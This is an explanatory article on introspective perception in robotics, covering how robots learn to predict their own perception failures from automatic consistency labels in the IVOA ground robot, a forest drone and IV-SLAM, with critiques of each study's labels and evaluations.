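# Robots that learn to predict their own perception failures from automatic consistency labels

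## How a robot can label its own perception errors

Mobile robots rely on perception algorithms, which turn camera images and other sensor readings into estimates such as how far away a surface is, whether a shape is a pedestrian, or where in a building the robot is. These algorithms make mistakes, many of them without any warning. Since the mid-2010s, several groups in robotics and computer vision have trained separate models to predict these mistakes from the sensor data, an approach called introspective perception. Training requires many examples of errors. People can mark these by hand in recordings, but a robot can label its own errors if another source on board, such as a better sensor, a second view or a later estimate, contradicts the algorithm often enough. Each disagreement then serves as a label.

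*IVOA* (introspective vision for obstacle avoidance; Rabiee and Biswas, 2019) used a small wheeled robot that detects obstacles with stereo vision. A stereo algorithm matches patches between the images from a left and a right camera and calculates distance from the shift between them. This method can fail on wet ground, for example, because a reflection in the water appears to be at a different depth from the water's surface. The algorithm then reports an obstacle where the robot could keep driving.

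To turn such mistakes into training examples, Rabiee and Biswas mounted a Kinect, a depth camera that measures distance with infrared light, on the robot. Their software used the stereo algorithm and the Kinect separately to check for obstacles within 10 centimetres of each point in a grid on the ground ahead. If only the stereo algorithm detected an obstacle, the software cut out the patch of camera image around that point and labelled it a phantom obstacle. If only the Kinect detected one, it labelled the patch a missed obstacle. If the two agreed, it labelled the stereo algorithm correct on that patch. A neural network then learned to sort patches into these classes. Without any Kinect data, the network correctly predicted that reflections in water would produce phantom obstacles in images from separate drives.

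The stereo algorithm in this example is the component, meaning the perception algorithm that someone wants to monitor. The Kinect is the supervisor, the source that the component's output has to agree with. The label that comes out of the comparison is a consistency label, and the network that learns from these labels is the checker. (Most papers call it an introspection model or introspection function.)

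The labelling software has much more information than the checker has at run time. Labelling can happen after the drive, so the software can use the extra sensor and every frame the robot recorded later. The checker receives only the raw input, in this case the image from one of the two cameras. It never measures the distance to the wet ground, but it can still predict the error because water has a recognisable look and the component tends to fail on things that look that way. A company could therefore fit the expensive sensor to a few robots and copy the finished checker to the rest.

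### Two ways to sample an error

Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, put the idea in a general form. They write the component's output at time t as the true state of the world plus an error:

x̂ₜ = xₜ ⊕ δxₜ, where δxₜ ~ φ(zₜ, yₜ₋₁)

Here x̂ₜ is the output, xₜ the truth and δxₜ the error. The symbol ⊕ generalizes addition, because quantities such as orientations do not add like ordinary numbers. The raw sensor reading is zₜ, and yₜ₋₁ is any earlier estimates the component uses. For example, a pedestrian tracker takes in the new image, another algorithm's detections and its own last estimate of where the pedestrians were. Many components use no such estimates, and for them yₜ₋₁ drops out.

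In the formula, φ, the probability distribution of the error, depends on the input. Engineers often use one fixed noise model for every image, typically a bell curve of constant width. When φ depends on the input, the same stereo algorithm can have a narrow error distribution over dry asphalt and a wide one over wet tile. The checker is a learned approximation of φ. In theory, training adjusts it to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between its predictions and the errors the robot has collected. In practice, Rabiee and Biswas simplify the task by having the network predict only the size of an error or its class.

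To collect errors, the robot would need the true state xₜ, which it does not have. Rabiee and Biswas offer two substitutes, each of which rests on an assumption.

One substitute for the true value is the output of a better sensor, the supervisor. The robot subtracts the supervisor's estimate from the component's and treats the difference as a sample from φ, which assumes that the supervisor's estimate is close to the truth. The supervisor can be slow because it can process the recordings afterwards. Rabiee and Biswas suggest using a method that reconstructs a scene in three dimensions from many photographs. The difference is actually the component's error minus the supervisor's, so when both make the same error (a shared miss), the errors cancel and the robot labels the component's estimate as correct.

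The other substitute is hindsight. A system that tracks its own position from a stream of images makes an estimate when each image arrives, then revises it as more images come in. At time t, it therefore has an improved estimate of an earlier state. Rabiee and Biswas carry this estimate forward to time t, using a transformation that accounts for the robot's movement in between, and subtract the result from the component's new output. They assume that estimates of a past state get more accurate as time passes, which they call reasonable for algorithms that update step by step. This holds for errors that change from one view to the next, but revision won't remove an error that repeats in every view. The transformation also has to be right. In their own localisation system, Rabiee and Biswas check it against a position estimate from a laser scanner, so their method still relied on a second sensor.

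A checker is also specific to one version of its component. Retraining the component changes φ, so the checker must learn the new distribution. Rabiee and Biswas expect a short round of further training to be enough after a small update.

### Scoring a checker

A checker makes a false alarm when it warns although the component is right, and a missed failure when it gives no warning although the component is wrong. Many papers call these "false positives" and "false negatives", but also use those terms for the component's own phantom and missed obstacles, so the two sets are easy to confuse. The counts below are invented, for a checker that judges 1,000 image patches.

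| | Component wrong | Component right |
|---|---|---|
| Checker warns | 80 | 40 (false alarms) |
| Checker silent | 20 (missed failures) | 860 |

Precision is the share of warnings that are justified, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of failures that the checker catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Overall accuracy is 94%, but a checker that never warned would reach 90% on the same patches. Lowering the threshold for warnings raises recall and usually lowers precision.

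Where to set the threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. In *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues (2015) point out that the worse mistake can differ between two products used on the same road. A self-driving car that goes ahead when something is in the way has a collision, while one that stops for nothing loses a little time. But for automatic emergency brakes in a car with a human driver, they consider a needless emergency stop worse than a missed chance to brake. For a checker, if a missed failure is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the robot should act on any predicted failure probability above one in ten, provided the probabilities are accurate.

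Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, proposed a way to score a checker without choosing a threshold. They ranked the test images from most to least reliable according to the checker, kept only the top share, and measured the component's accuracy on those images. With a good checker, accuracy is high when the share is small and falls gradually as the share grows, while with a checker no better than chance it stays flat. They also used a points system in which the component earns one point for a right answer, loses half a point for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining to answer. They then varied the penalty to see when the checker helped. In the most favourable of six applications, it helped for any penalty between 0.14 and 9 points, and in the least favourable, only between 0.41 and 0.67. Outside those ranges, it was best to always answer or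 never answer.

If the component is a neural network, it can supply a measure of its own uncertainty, so a separate checker is not the only option. In dropout sampling, the network processes the same input many times, with a different random selection of its units switched off each time, and the spread of the outputs measures the uncertainty. Engineers can also train an ensemble, which is several copies of the network that start from different random weights, and use the disagreement between the copies as the measure.

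The compute needed for both methods grows in proportion to the number of passes or copies. Rabiee and Biswas argue that a separate checker needs less compute, because it can be a much smaller network than the component, and that it also works for components that are not neural networks, such as a geometric stereo algorithm. Their 2019 checker lost part of this saving because it processed every patch twenty times with dropout so that the robot could disregard the checker's uncertain predictions.

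### Earlier work, and what automatic labels changed

Roboticists used the term "introspection" before they applied it to perception errors. In his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments*, Morris (2007) developed a framework for robots that monitor their own operating state and tested it underground, including in flooded, muddy and smoke-filled spaces. He focused on failing hardware, unexpected disturbances and software that relies on invalid assumptions. He set aside perception of the environment, which he considered a problem that researchers already understood well.

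Researchers at Oxford extended this work to perception. In *Knowing When We Don't Know* (2013), Grimmett, Paul and colleagues trained five common classifiers to tell stop signs from signs that prohibit lorries. All five scored similarly on the usual measures, with 100% precision and 96.5% to 99.5% recall on the test images. The researchers then tested the classifiers on kinds of road sign that had not appeared in training, so every answer would be wrong and the best response was to be unsure. They measured uncertainty by normalised entropy, which is 0 when a classifier puts all its probability on one answer and 1 when it spreads the probability evenly. Across five unfamiliar signs, a LogitBoost classifier's average entropy ranged from 0.007 to 0.021, which is near certainty, while a Gaussian process classifier's ranged from 0.26 to 0.80.

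They attribute the difference to how the methods use their training data. LogitBoost fits a single model and applies it everywhere. A Gaussian process averages over all the models that fit the training data, whose predictions diverge far from that data. The advantage was uneven. On one of the five signs, the Gaussian process was hardly less confident than a support vector machine (0.259 against 0.255), and on traffic lights the Gaussian processes were also less confident in many correct answers.

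This kind of self-assessment relies on the classifier's own probabilities, so it doesn't work for a component that gives none. Zhang and colleagues ran existing vision systems on images with known answers and scored each system on each image. They then trained a simple model to predict that score from general image features, such as colour, texture and the layout of lines, rather than from the system's output. The model did better than chance for systems that label image regions, estimate camera geometry and predict how memorable a photograph is. When a system had its own confidence score, that confidence score often did better than the model, and combining the two did better than either alone.

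Zhang and colleagues also address the objection that if a model can learn where a component fails, the same effort could have gone into improving the component. They reply that many components do not learn at all, and that when a task has a huge number of possible outputs, knowing that one is wrong reveals very little about which is right. This reply is weaker for a learned component that only answers yes or no, because reliably knowing that its answer is wrong would reveal the correct one. Zhang and colleagues accept that in such cases a checker may only identify images on which the answer should not be trusted. One of their own results fits the objection. The checker still helped with the memorability predictor, which already used many of the same image features, but it helped less there than elsewhere.

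All of this depended on known answers. Zhang and colleagues took most of theirs from annotated research datasets, and they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label one collection of face photographs. Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, could not do that for a drone in a forest, because they needed to know, for every frame in several hours of video, which flight paths would have hit a tree. They instead mounted a pair of stereo cameras next to the drone's single navigation camera and treated the stereo result as the truth. This gave them 60,000 images with depth information without manual annotation.

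Rabiee and Biswas nevertheless list the drone among the systems that need labelled failures before deployment. This is consistent with the drone's labels being automatic, since they came from flights made to collect data before the checker went into use. Rabiee and Biswas want robots to keep collecting labels wherever they work, so that the checker keeps learning from those places. They say this minimizes unfamiliar data, but it can do so only where the supervisor also works, and sunlight interferes with the infrared camera of the Kinect they used as the supervisor in 2019. They could collect labels indoors, and outdoors when there was not much sun, so brightly sunlit ground remained unfamiliar to that checker.

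## A forest drone that learned from its stereo cameras

Daftry and colleagues used a small quadrotor to fly low among trees. It could not carry a scanning laser, so it steered by a single forward-facing camera. The camera streamed images to a computer on the ground, which estimated the distances ahead, chose a path and sent it back to the drone. The checker had to predict when those estimates were too inaccurate to steer by.

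### From a depth map to a label

When a camera moves, near objects shift across the picture more than far ones, and the component calculates distance from this shift. Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) describe the component in a companion paper, *Robust Monocular Flight in Cluttered Outdoor Environments*. The software searches for the camera movement that best lines up the brightness of one frame with that of the next, then calculates a distance for each pixel that has shifted far enough. The depth map has gaps, typically on surfaces without texture. Flying straight ahead produces the least shift, and a sharp turn between two frames can make the software lose track of the camera's movement.

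A planner then compares 78 candidate paths, each five metres long, with the depth map and picks the best one. To label an image, Daftry and colleagues ran this process twice, once with the component's depth map and once with a map from the stereo pair. Each run classed every path as free or blocked. The label y is the share of paths on which the two runs agreed:

y = (number of paths with the same verdict in both runs) / 78

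If the runs agree on 62 of the 78 paths, the label is 62/78, or 0.79.

This label does not count depth errors that make no difference to steering. If the component places a tree at 14 metres when it stands at 12, all the five-metre paths stay free and the label does not change. But the label gives the same weight to phantom and missed obstacles. The 16 wrong verdicts in the example could all be phantom obstacles, which would make the drone take a detour, or all missed obstacles, any of which could cause a crash. The companion paper calls only missed obstacles potentially fatal, but the label does not reflect this difference.

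### The checker and its data

The checker has two neural networks. One takes the current image, and the other takes the optical flow, a map of how far each part of the picture has moved between consecutive frames. Daftry and colleagues added the second network because the component often fails when the drone turns sharply, and a turn is much easier to detect from several frames than from one. Another layer combines the outputs of both networks into a list of features, which a support vector machine, a simple classifier, turns into a score between 0 and 1. A high score means the component will probably fail.

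The researchers' dataset, named BIRD after the project, covers summer and winter, but its 60,000 images were too few to train such large networks from scratch. They therefore first trained the image network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the flow network on about 20,000 short videos of people performing actions.

The researchers trained the checker on 50,000 images and tested it on 10,000. They kept continuous stretches of video together because neighbouring frames look almost the same, and a random split would have put near-copies of the training images into the test. Daftry (2016) states in his master's thesis, *Towards Scalable Visual Navigation of Micro Aerial Vehicles*, that the training and test images came from the same site. The test therefore shows how the checker does on new flights through familiar woodland, but not how it would do in another forest.

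### Error-versus-failure-rate curves

Daftry and colleagues scored the checker by adapting the ranking method of Zhang and colleagues to measure the component's average depth error in metres instead of its accuracy. They plotted this error against the share of images kept to get an error-versus-failure-rate curve, which rises from left to right if the checker is good.

The paper defines "failure rate" as the proportion of images on which the system declines to answer, but uses the term on its charts for the proportion that the system keeps. A failure rate of 0.25 on the charts therefore means that the system discards three quarters of the images.

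The checker's curve was well below the flat line that a random order would give. It was also below the curve for a baseline that ranked the images by the component's own uncertainty. The component calculates a variance for each distance it estimates, and the baseline averaged these variances over each image.

Daftry and colleagues ran similar experiments with two other methods of estimating depth from one camera, a neural network and a non-linear regression. The regression was the least accurate. Its own confidence ranked the images little better than chance, while the checker ranked them much better. They concluded that the approach works for any component, although all three components did the same task in the same woods.

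### Is the input a better guide than the component's own confidence?

Daftry and colleagues argue that predicting failures from the raw images is more effective than using the component's uncertainty, but their comparison is narrower than this claim. The checker learned from 50,000 labelled images, while the baseline was a plain average with no training, so the checker's advantage could come from either the images or the training. A fairer baseline would have been a model trained on the same labels but given the component's outputs, such as the variance of each pixel and the size of the gaps in the depth map.

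The average variance is also a poor summary of the component's output, because only pixels with a distance have a variance. An image could have a low average even if the component measured a few pixels well and missed everything else.

The same variances were quite useful when the drone used them pixel by pixel. The planner worked with three versions of the depth map: the best estimate, one with every distance a standard deviation shorter, and one with every distance a standard deviation longer. It chose the path with the lowest average chance of collision across the three. According to Daftry, this lengthened the average flight by up to 78% compared with using only the best estimate. The checker's single score for the whole image could not have helped the planner in this way, because it does not show which part of the scene is doubtful.

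Zhang and colleagues had found that a system's own confidence often predicted failure better than a model that saw only the input, and that combining the two worked best. Daftry and colleagues also expected a combination to do better but did not test one.

They also argue that the checker could save computing time, because it needs only the images and could reject a bad one before the component processes it. On this drone, however, the checker was slower than the component. The component produced 15 depth maps a second and the checker produced two scores a second, according to Saxena (2017), *Supervised Learning of Corrective Maneuvers for Vision-Based Autonomous Flight*, a later thesis on the same drone. At 1.5 metres per second, the drone flew 75 centimetres between scores.

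### The flights

In the flight tests, any score above 0.5 set off an alarm. The drone then stopped following its planned path and moved sideways or vertically for three seconds, until the score improved. Daftry and colleagues allowed no turns in these manoeuvres, because turning was a common cause of failure. They measured how far the drone flew before the pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. The average was over 1,000 metres with the checker and about 580 metres without it, as Daftry reports in his thesis.

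Part of this gain may come from the manoeuvres themselves rather than the checker's predictions. Moving sideways produces much more shift between frames than flying forward, so it should improve the depth map whenever the drone does it. Flights with the same manoeuvres at random times would have separated the two effects, but neither the paper nor the thesis reports any. In the thesis, flights in which the component's variance triggered the manoeuvres were shorter than those with the checker, which suggests that the timing of the alarms mattered.

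The paper also seems to have swapped its tree densities. It describes areas of "low and high" clutter with about one tree per 6 × 6 metres and one per 12 × 12 metres, "respectively", but the first density is four times the second. An earlier paper from the group, *Vision and Learning for Deliberative Monocular Cluttered Flight* (Dey, Shankar and colleagues, 2014), gives the same figures for "high and low" clutter, in that order. Daftry's thesis repeats the mistake. The error probably does not affect the results, because the charts label the areas only as low and high density.

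The drone didn't carry the stereo pair on these flights, so there was nothing to check the alarms against. Daftry and colleagues looked at some of the images that triggered them and found overexposed pictures, sharp turns and open ground, which the checker had not seen in training. These could plausibly make the component fail, but the images cannot show how many alarms were false or how many failures the checker missed.

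### When the light blinds every camera

The stereo pair uses ordinary cameras to measure distance, so strong glare or darkness can make it fail along with the component. Suppose a tree trunk in front of the sun blocks ten of the 78 paths, and both depth maps have a gap where the trunk stands. Dey and colleagues describe a planner with the same number of paths that penalises a path for each mapped point the drone would hit. A gap contains no points, so paths through it look free. If the 2016 planner worked the same way, both runs would class the ten paths as free and agree on all 78. The label would be 1.0, although the true share of correct verdicts would be 68/78, or 0.87. The checker would learn from this shared miss that such images are safe.

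The label can also count the component's correct measurements of the trunk as errors if glare affects only the stereo pair.

Bad light was common in these woods. Dey and colleagues show examples of pilots taking over because of sun flare and trees backlit by bright sun. *Learning Robust Failure Response for Autonomous Vision Based Flight* (Saxena, Kurtz and Hebert, 2017) reports later experiments with the same drone, in which most perception failures came from poor lighting, ranging from overexposure to strong shadows. The reference was therefore least dependable for the most common cause of failure. It was much better suited to failures caused by movement, because the two stereo images are taken at the same moment, so a sharp turn does not upset the comparison between them.

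The error-versus-failure-rate curves cannot reveal shared misses either, because they measure the component's error against the same stereo pair. Only the flights test for such misses independently, since a drone that flies into a gap in the map may hit a tree.

Saxena's thesis argues that the stereo pair is the best depth reference available outdoors without a map made in advance. A laser scanner supplies its own light, so it would have avoided much of the problem. It was too heavy for this drone, but people could have collected the labels on foot by carrying the camera and a laser through the woods together.

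### Learning which way to move after an alarm

Saxena and colleagues later carried the drone by hand so that it could learn which emergency manoeuvre suits which image. The 2016 drone had used fixed manoeuvres. They judged it almost impossible to label each image with the cause of the failure, so they recorded only whether a manoeuvre ended the failure.

The researchers gave the drone four options: move half a metre to the left or right, or turn 45 degrees to the left or right, with each manoeuvre taking five seconds. They walked through the forest with it for over 20 kilometres. At each alarm, they performed one of the manoeuvres and recorded whether the alarm stopped. This gave them 825 alarms, about one every 24 metres.

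They trained two support vector machines on features from the checker's image network, one using images in which the manoeuvre had worked and the other using images in which it had failed. For each manoeuvre, the first gives a probability p₊ and the second gives p₋, and the drone performs the manoeuvre with the highest ratio p₊/p₋. If turning left has p₊ = 0.4 and p₋ = 0.2, its ratio is 2. If moving right has p₊ = 0.3 and p₋ = 0.1, its ratio is 3, so the drone moves right.

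In flight, the chosen manoeuvre ended 66% of the alarms, against 43% for a random choice. When the researchers carried the drone, the figures were 69% and 45%. The flight result with the learned choice covers 166 alarms, according to the counts in Saxena's thesis, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. But the researchers used the checker itself to judge whether the drone had recovered, so a manoeuvre counted as a success when the score fell below the threshold, even if the depth map was still wrong. This could happen if the drone turned towards something on which the checker misses failures.

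The distances are harder to interpret:

| System | Average flight before the pilot took over |
|---|---|
| No checker (Daftry) | about 580 m |
| Checker with fixed manoeuvres (Daftry and colleagues) | over 1,000 m |
| Checker with learned manoeuvres (Saxena) | 1,232 m |

Saxena and colleagues describe their forest as having two trees per 4 × 4 metres, more than four times the density of the 2016 drone's densest area, but they compare the distances as if the forests were similar. According to Saxena's thesis, the 1,232-metre average comes from roughly 4 kilometres of flight, so it depends on only about three interventions.

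The paper and the thesis also count interventions differently. In the paper, the drone tried another manoeuvre if one failed, and the pilot took over after three failures in a row. In the thesis, the drone landed on the spot after one failed manoeuvre, and this did not count as an intervention. Under that rule, the 56 alarms that the learned choice failed to clear would all have ended in landings that are left out of the average.

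The manoeuvres also add about a third to the flying time, assuming five seconds per manoeuvre, an alarm every 24 metres and a speed of 1.5 metres per second. More recently, *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages* (2026) reports that when a drone temporarily loses its vision, braking and briefly retracing the route lengthens the flight by roughly 9 to 14 seconds. That method still needs testing on physical drones.

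In his thesis, Saxena also tried to prevent alarms. He trained models to predict whether a manoeuvre would improve the checker's score, so that the drone could move before the score crossed the threshold. A version that gave more weight to images where a manoeuvre had made a large difference raised the average flight to 1,318 metres. A version without this weighting averaged only 948 metres, because it usually predicted that manoeuvres would make no difference and so seldom performed them.

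## A ground robot that learned from a depth camera

The drone's checker gave each image a single score, and its labels treated phantom and missed obstacles alike. Rabiee and Biswas wanted the checker on their wheeled robot to predict which part of an image would mislead the stereo algorithm, and whether the result would be a phantom or a missed obstacle. A route planner could then slow down and look again at a likely phantom, but steer away from an area where an obstacle had likely been missed.

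### From a point on the floor to a label

The robot was a Jackal, a small four-wheeled vehicle, with a pair of stereo cameras and a Kinect that each recorded 30 times a second. According to *Developing Intelligent Vision* (2019), a blog post by the manufacturer, Clearpath Robotics, it also carried a lidar (laser scanner) for other research. The researchers steered the robot with a joystick and labelled the recordings afterwards. Manual driving probably produced more examples of phantom obstacles, because a robot relying on its own stereo algorithm would have stopped in front of them.

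Their main component was JPP-C, a fast stereo algorithm that does not build a full depth map. It takes a point in space, calculates where that point would appear in the left and right images, and compares the two places. If a surface is at that point, both cameras record the same piece of it, so the two places look alike. JPP-C assumes that every obstacle stands on the ground, so it does not account for hanging ones.

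For each grid point on the ground, the labelling software of Rabiee and Biswas checks with both sensors whether the space within 10 centimetres is clear. For the Kinect's check, it first converts the depth image into a cloud of points in three dimensions. It then calculates where the ground point appears in the left camera's image, cuts out a patch of 100 × 100 pixels centred there, and gives the patch one of four labels:

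| | Kinect finds clear ground | Kinect finds an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| **Stereo finds clear ground** | correctly clear | missed obstacle |
| **Stereo finds an obstacle** | phantom obstacle | correctly detected obstacle |

When a wet floor reflects something, the left and right images do not match at floor height. The stereo algorithm then wrongly detects a hole, which counts as an obstacle, so the patch is labeled "phantom obstacle".

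In their 2023 paper, Rabiee and Biswas instead define the two errors by distance, so an estimate that is too short is a phantom obstacle and one that is too long is a missed obstacle. This conflicts with the 2019 rule on the wet floor. A reflection looks farther away than the floor, so it would be a missed obstacle under the 2023 definition, but the same paper still describes water reflections as a cause of phantom obstacles. The 2019 rule suits a robot deciding whether to drive on, because the floor is safe and the robot doesn't need to stop.

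### The patch classifier

The software cuts the left camera's image, which is 960 × 600 pixels, into overlapping patches of 100 × 100 pixels, each 20 pixels from the next. This makes 44 patches across and 26 down. (The paper gives 49 across, which does not fit the other figures.)

Each patch goes through a neural network with the layout of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Five convolutional layers pick out visual patterns, and three fully connected layers combine them into four probabilities, one for each label. The probabilities from all the patches form four maps of the image, each showing where one outcome is likely.

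The network processes each patch twenty times with dropout, each time switching off about half of the units in front of the first two fully connected layers. The average of the twenty results is the prediction, and their variance measures its uncertainty. For example, if half of the passes give a phantom obstacle a probability of 0.88 and the other half give 0.92, the average is 0.9 and the variance is 0.0004, so the prediction is stable. If the passes split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.09.

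The software then smooths each map by averaging neighbouring patches. It gives a patch its most probable label if the variance there is below a threshold, and otherwise makes no prediction.

Twenty passes for each of 1,144 patches is nearly 23,000 passes per image. Much of this computation is avoidable because the random switching only affects the fully connected layers. The convolutional layers produce the same result every time, so a program could run them once per patch and repeat only the rest.

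Using one camera also saves computing time, but it hides some causes of failure. If mud covers the right lens, the stereo algorithm can fail across the whole scene while the left image looks normal, so the checker has no basis for a warning.

In 2023, Rabiee and Biswas turned the four probabilities into a rough version of the error distribution φ. Let e be the estimated distance minus the true one, α the largest error they tolerate and R the maximum range of the stereo algorithm. The density of the distribution is then constant over each of three intervals:

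- p(phantom) / (R − α) for e between −R and −α
- p(correct) / 2α for e between −α and α
- p(missed) / (R − α) for e between α and R

Here p(correct) is the sum of the probabilities of the two correct labels. With α = 0.5 metres, R = 5.5 metres and probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the densities are 0.16, 0.15 and 0.01 per metre. This distribution cannot show whether an error is more likely to be one metre or four. Rabiee and Biswas chose it because it is easier to learn than a continuous curve and still helps predict when the robot will fail at its task.

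### Predictions on new drives

The robot covered more than 1.4 kilometres, indoors on tile and carpet in several buildings and outdoors on dry and wet asphalt, concrete and tile. The software cut about 6 million patches from about 120,000 recorded frames. The robot moved only a centimetre or two between frames, so there are far fewer different scenes than patches.

Rabiee and Biswas held out whole drives for testing, but made sure that both the training and test sets included every type of terrain. The test therefore shows how well the checker works on new drives over familiar terrain, but not on terrain absent from the training data.

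Two confusion matrices, one for indoor and one for outdoor drives, show how often the checker chose each label for patches of each true kind. In both settings, the checker caught a large part of the component's errors and predicted their type correctly. When it failed to predict an error, it still correctly detected that there was an obstacle. For example, it might label an obstacle that the component missed as correctly detected.

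This kind of mistake is less serious than it looks, because the robot also has the stereo algorithm's output. If the checker's label is "correctly detected obstacle" but the stereo algorithm has found clear ground, the robot could treat the contradiction as a warning, although the matrix counts the case as a missed failure.

More generally, the stereo output rules out two of the four labels. Suppose the stereo algorithm reports an obstacle and the checker gives these probabilities:

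| Label | Probability |
|---|---|
| correctly clear | 0.45 |
| phantom obstacle | 0.30 |
| missed obstacle | 0.20 |
| correctly detected obstacle | 0.05 |

IVOA picks the most probable of the four labels, which here is "correctly clear", so it gives no warning. But the stereo algorithm did report an obstacle, which leaves only "phantom obstacle" and "correctly detected obstacle". Between these two, the probability of a phantom is 0.30 / 0.35, or 86%. IVOA does not make this correction. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) suggests that checkers of this general type might improve with more information about the component, such as a neural network's internal activations. JPP-C has no activations, but giving IVOA its output would help.

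The objection that the effort could have gone into a better component is strong here, because the stereo algorithm outputs only a yes or no at each grid point. Rabiee and Biswas prefer to rely on stereo geometry and use the neural network only to predict where the stereo fails. They believe this makes a robot more robust in new places, but they did not compare IVOA with a network that detects obstacles directly.

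To test the uncertainty measure, they ranked the test patches by variance and removed the most uncertain ones step by step. Accuracy rose steadily and passed 96% with 70% of the patches left, about 6 points higher than without filtering. The removed patches came about equally from all four labels, so the gain did not come from dropping one difficult label.

Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies for the four labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A checker that always answered "correctly clear" would score 25%. This average is a fairer measure than the share of all patches labeled correctly, but it does not show how many warnings are justified. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patches are phantom obstacles, and the checker catches 96 of them but also gives that label to 2% of the rest. It then raises 198 false alarms, so only about a third of its warnings are right.

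The filtered result also excludes 30% of the patches, but the robot still has to drive past whatever they show. Treating them all as doubtful would often make it needlessly cautious, while ignoring them would leave it without warnings on the patches where the checker is least accurate.

### Grouping the errors by cause

Rabiee and Biswas also used the checker to find out why the stereo algorithm failed. They kept the most confident half of the checker's error predictions on the test data. For each patch, they recorded the 256 values that the network computes in its second fully connected layer. Patches that the network processes similarly have similar values.

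They compressed these values into a two-dimensional plot and judged from it that there were two groups. They then sorted the patches into those groups by applying k-means, a standard clustering method, to the original values. One group contained reflections and glare, and the other contained dark strips at the foot of walls. The network had been trained without information about either cause. A developer could use such a result to choose a fix, such as fitting polarising filters to the cameras to reduce reflections.

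The grouping covers only the more confident half of the errors that the checker predicted, so it cannot show a cause of failure that the checker does not recognise. It also sorts every patch into one of two groups, which can hide rarer causes.

### A second stereo algorithm

To test whether the approach depended on JPP-C, Rabiee and Biswas used the same labelling procedure to train a new checker for ELAS, a stereo method that matches every pixel and reconstructs the whole scene. Because the software compares recordings, switching stereo methods only requires running the new one over the old images, without new drives.

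They compare the two components on a scene with a plain wall and a reflection on a tiled floor. Both stereo algorithms mistake the reflection for a hole. JPP-C also misses the wall, while ELAS detects it. JPP-C probably misses it because all parts of a blank wall look alike, so the left and right images match at floor height even though there is no floor there.

The checker for JPP-C correctly gave the wall a high probability of failure, and the checker for ELAS correctly did not. This is good evidence that a checker learns a particular algorithm's weaknesses rather than which images look difficult. But it comes from only one scene, and Rabiee and Biswas give no accuracy figures for the ELAS checker. They later repeated the experiment in simulation with a neural network as the component.

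### What the Kinect could not label

All the accuracy figures measure agreement with the Kinect, so they cannot reveal anything the Kinect also missed. The drone's flights were a separate test, but the Jackal did not use its checker's predictions to drive in 2019. Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, later used such predictions to plan routes.

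Sunlight drowns out the Kinect's infrared signal, so Rabiee and Biswas could not label the stereo failures that strong sun causes, such as those from overexposed pavement or a low sun shining into the lens. The checker may have learned something useful from the glare of lamps and wet ground, but the researchers could not test this without labels from sunny places.

According to the Clearpath Robotics blog post, a disagreement counts as a failure only where the depth sensor is known to be more reliable. The published algorithm lacks this safeguard. It would exclude sunny places, but somebody has to know in advance which places are suitable. It also would not help with surfaces in a suitable place that the sensor cannot measure reliably.

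Glass, mirrors and dark surfaces are likely examples. Rabiee and Biswas give no measurements for them, but the way the two sensors work suggests what would happen:

| Surface | Stereo algorithm | Kinect | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear glass door | matches the floor behind the glass | light passes through and measures the floor behind | correctly clear (shared miss) |
| Mirror reaching the floor | matches the reflected floor | light bounces off and measures the reflected room | correctly clear (shared miss) |
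| Plain black box | may miss it for lack of texture | little light returns, so there may be no reading | depends on how the software treats gaps |

Glass doors are the most dangerous case. The checker would train on patches of glass doors labeled as safe ground, and the more of them the robot recorded, the more confidently the checker would predict that the stereo algorithm was correct there.

The label for the black box depends on how the software treats missing depth readings, which Rabiee and Biswas do not describe. If it treats them as clear ground, the box becomes a shared miss. If it treats them as obstacles, it labels the box correctly but also marks a flat black doormat as a missed obstacle. Discarding patches without a reading is safest, but then the checker gets no examples of very dark surfaces.

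The stereo algorithm seems to fail on the dark strips at the foot of walls, perhaps because they have little texture, but the errors could instead come from the Kinect, which may also fail on dark material. If the Kinect reported clear ground where the stereo algorithm correctly detected the wall, the software would have labelled the correct detection as a phantom obstacle.

The 10-centimetre rule could also produce errors there. If the Kinect places a wall 10.5 centimetres from a grid point and the stereo algorithm places it at 9.5, the label is "phantom obstacle", although the measurements differ by only one centimetre. Such borderline cases occur wherever an obstacle meets the floor. Measuring a few of these walls by hand would have shown how many of the labels were right.

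Rabiee and Biswas consider a three-dimensional lidar the ideal supervisor because it is accurate over long distances and in varied weather. It could have labelled the sunlit pavement. The lidar already on the Jackal had only sixteen beams, which leave wide gaps on the ground, and this may be why the researchers used the Kinect instead. Like the Kinect, a lidar measures with light, so it would have much the same trouble with glass and mirrors.

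In 2023, Rabiee and Biswas suggested a slower alternative, reconstructing the scene from many photographs. This works in sunlight but relies on visible texture, so it could fail on the same blank wall as JPP-C. An ultrasonic sensor would detect the glass door because sound bounces off glass. But its beam is too wide to show which small patch of the image contains the obstacle, so it could only mark a whole region as doubtful.

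## Visual localisation that learned from its own later estimates

The Kinect supplied the reference for every label that trained IVOA. A robot that locates itself from camera images can take much of the reference from its own later estimates. *IV-SLAM* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2020) used such estimates to train a checker for a localisation system. The checker's predictions go back into that system rather than to a route planner, so they change the robot's estimate of where it is.

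### Tracking a camera and building a map together

Visual simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) uses camera images to estimate a robot's movement and map its surroundings at the same time. Rabiee and Biswas worked with the stereo version of ORB-SLAM, a widely used visual SLAM program.

The program's front end picks out features, which are small, distinctive spots such as the corner of a window frame, in each image and looks for them in later images. Its back end estimates each feature's position in space, called a map point, and the camera's pose (its position and orientation) for each image.

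To judge a pose, the back end calculates where a map point should appear in the image and compares this with where the front end found the feature. If the window corner should be at pixel (400, 200) and the front end found it at (403, 204), the reprojection error is 5 pixels. Bundle adjustment then adjusts all the poses and map points together to minimise the overall error.

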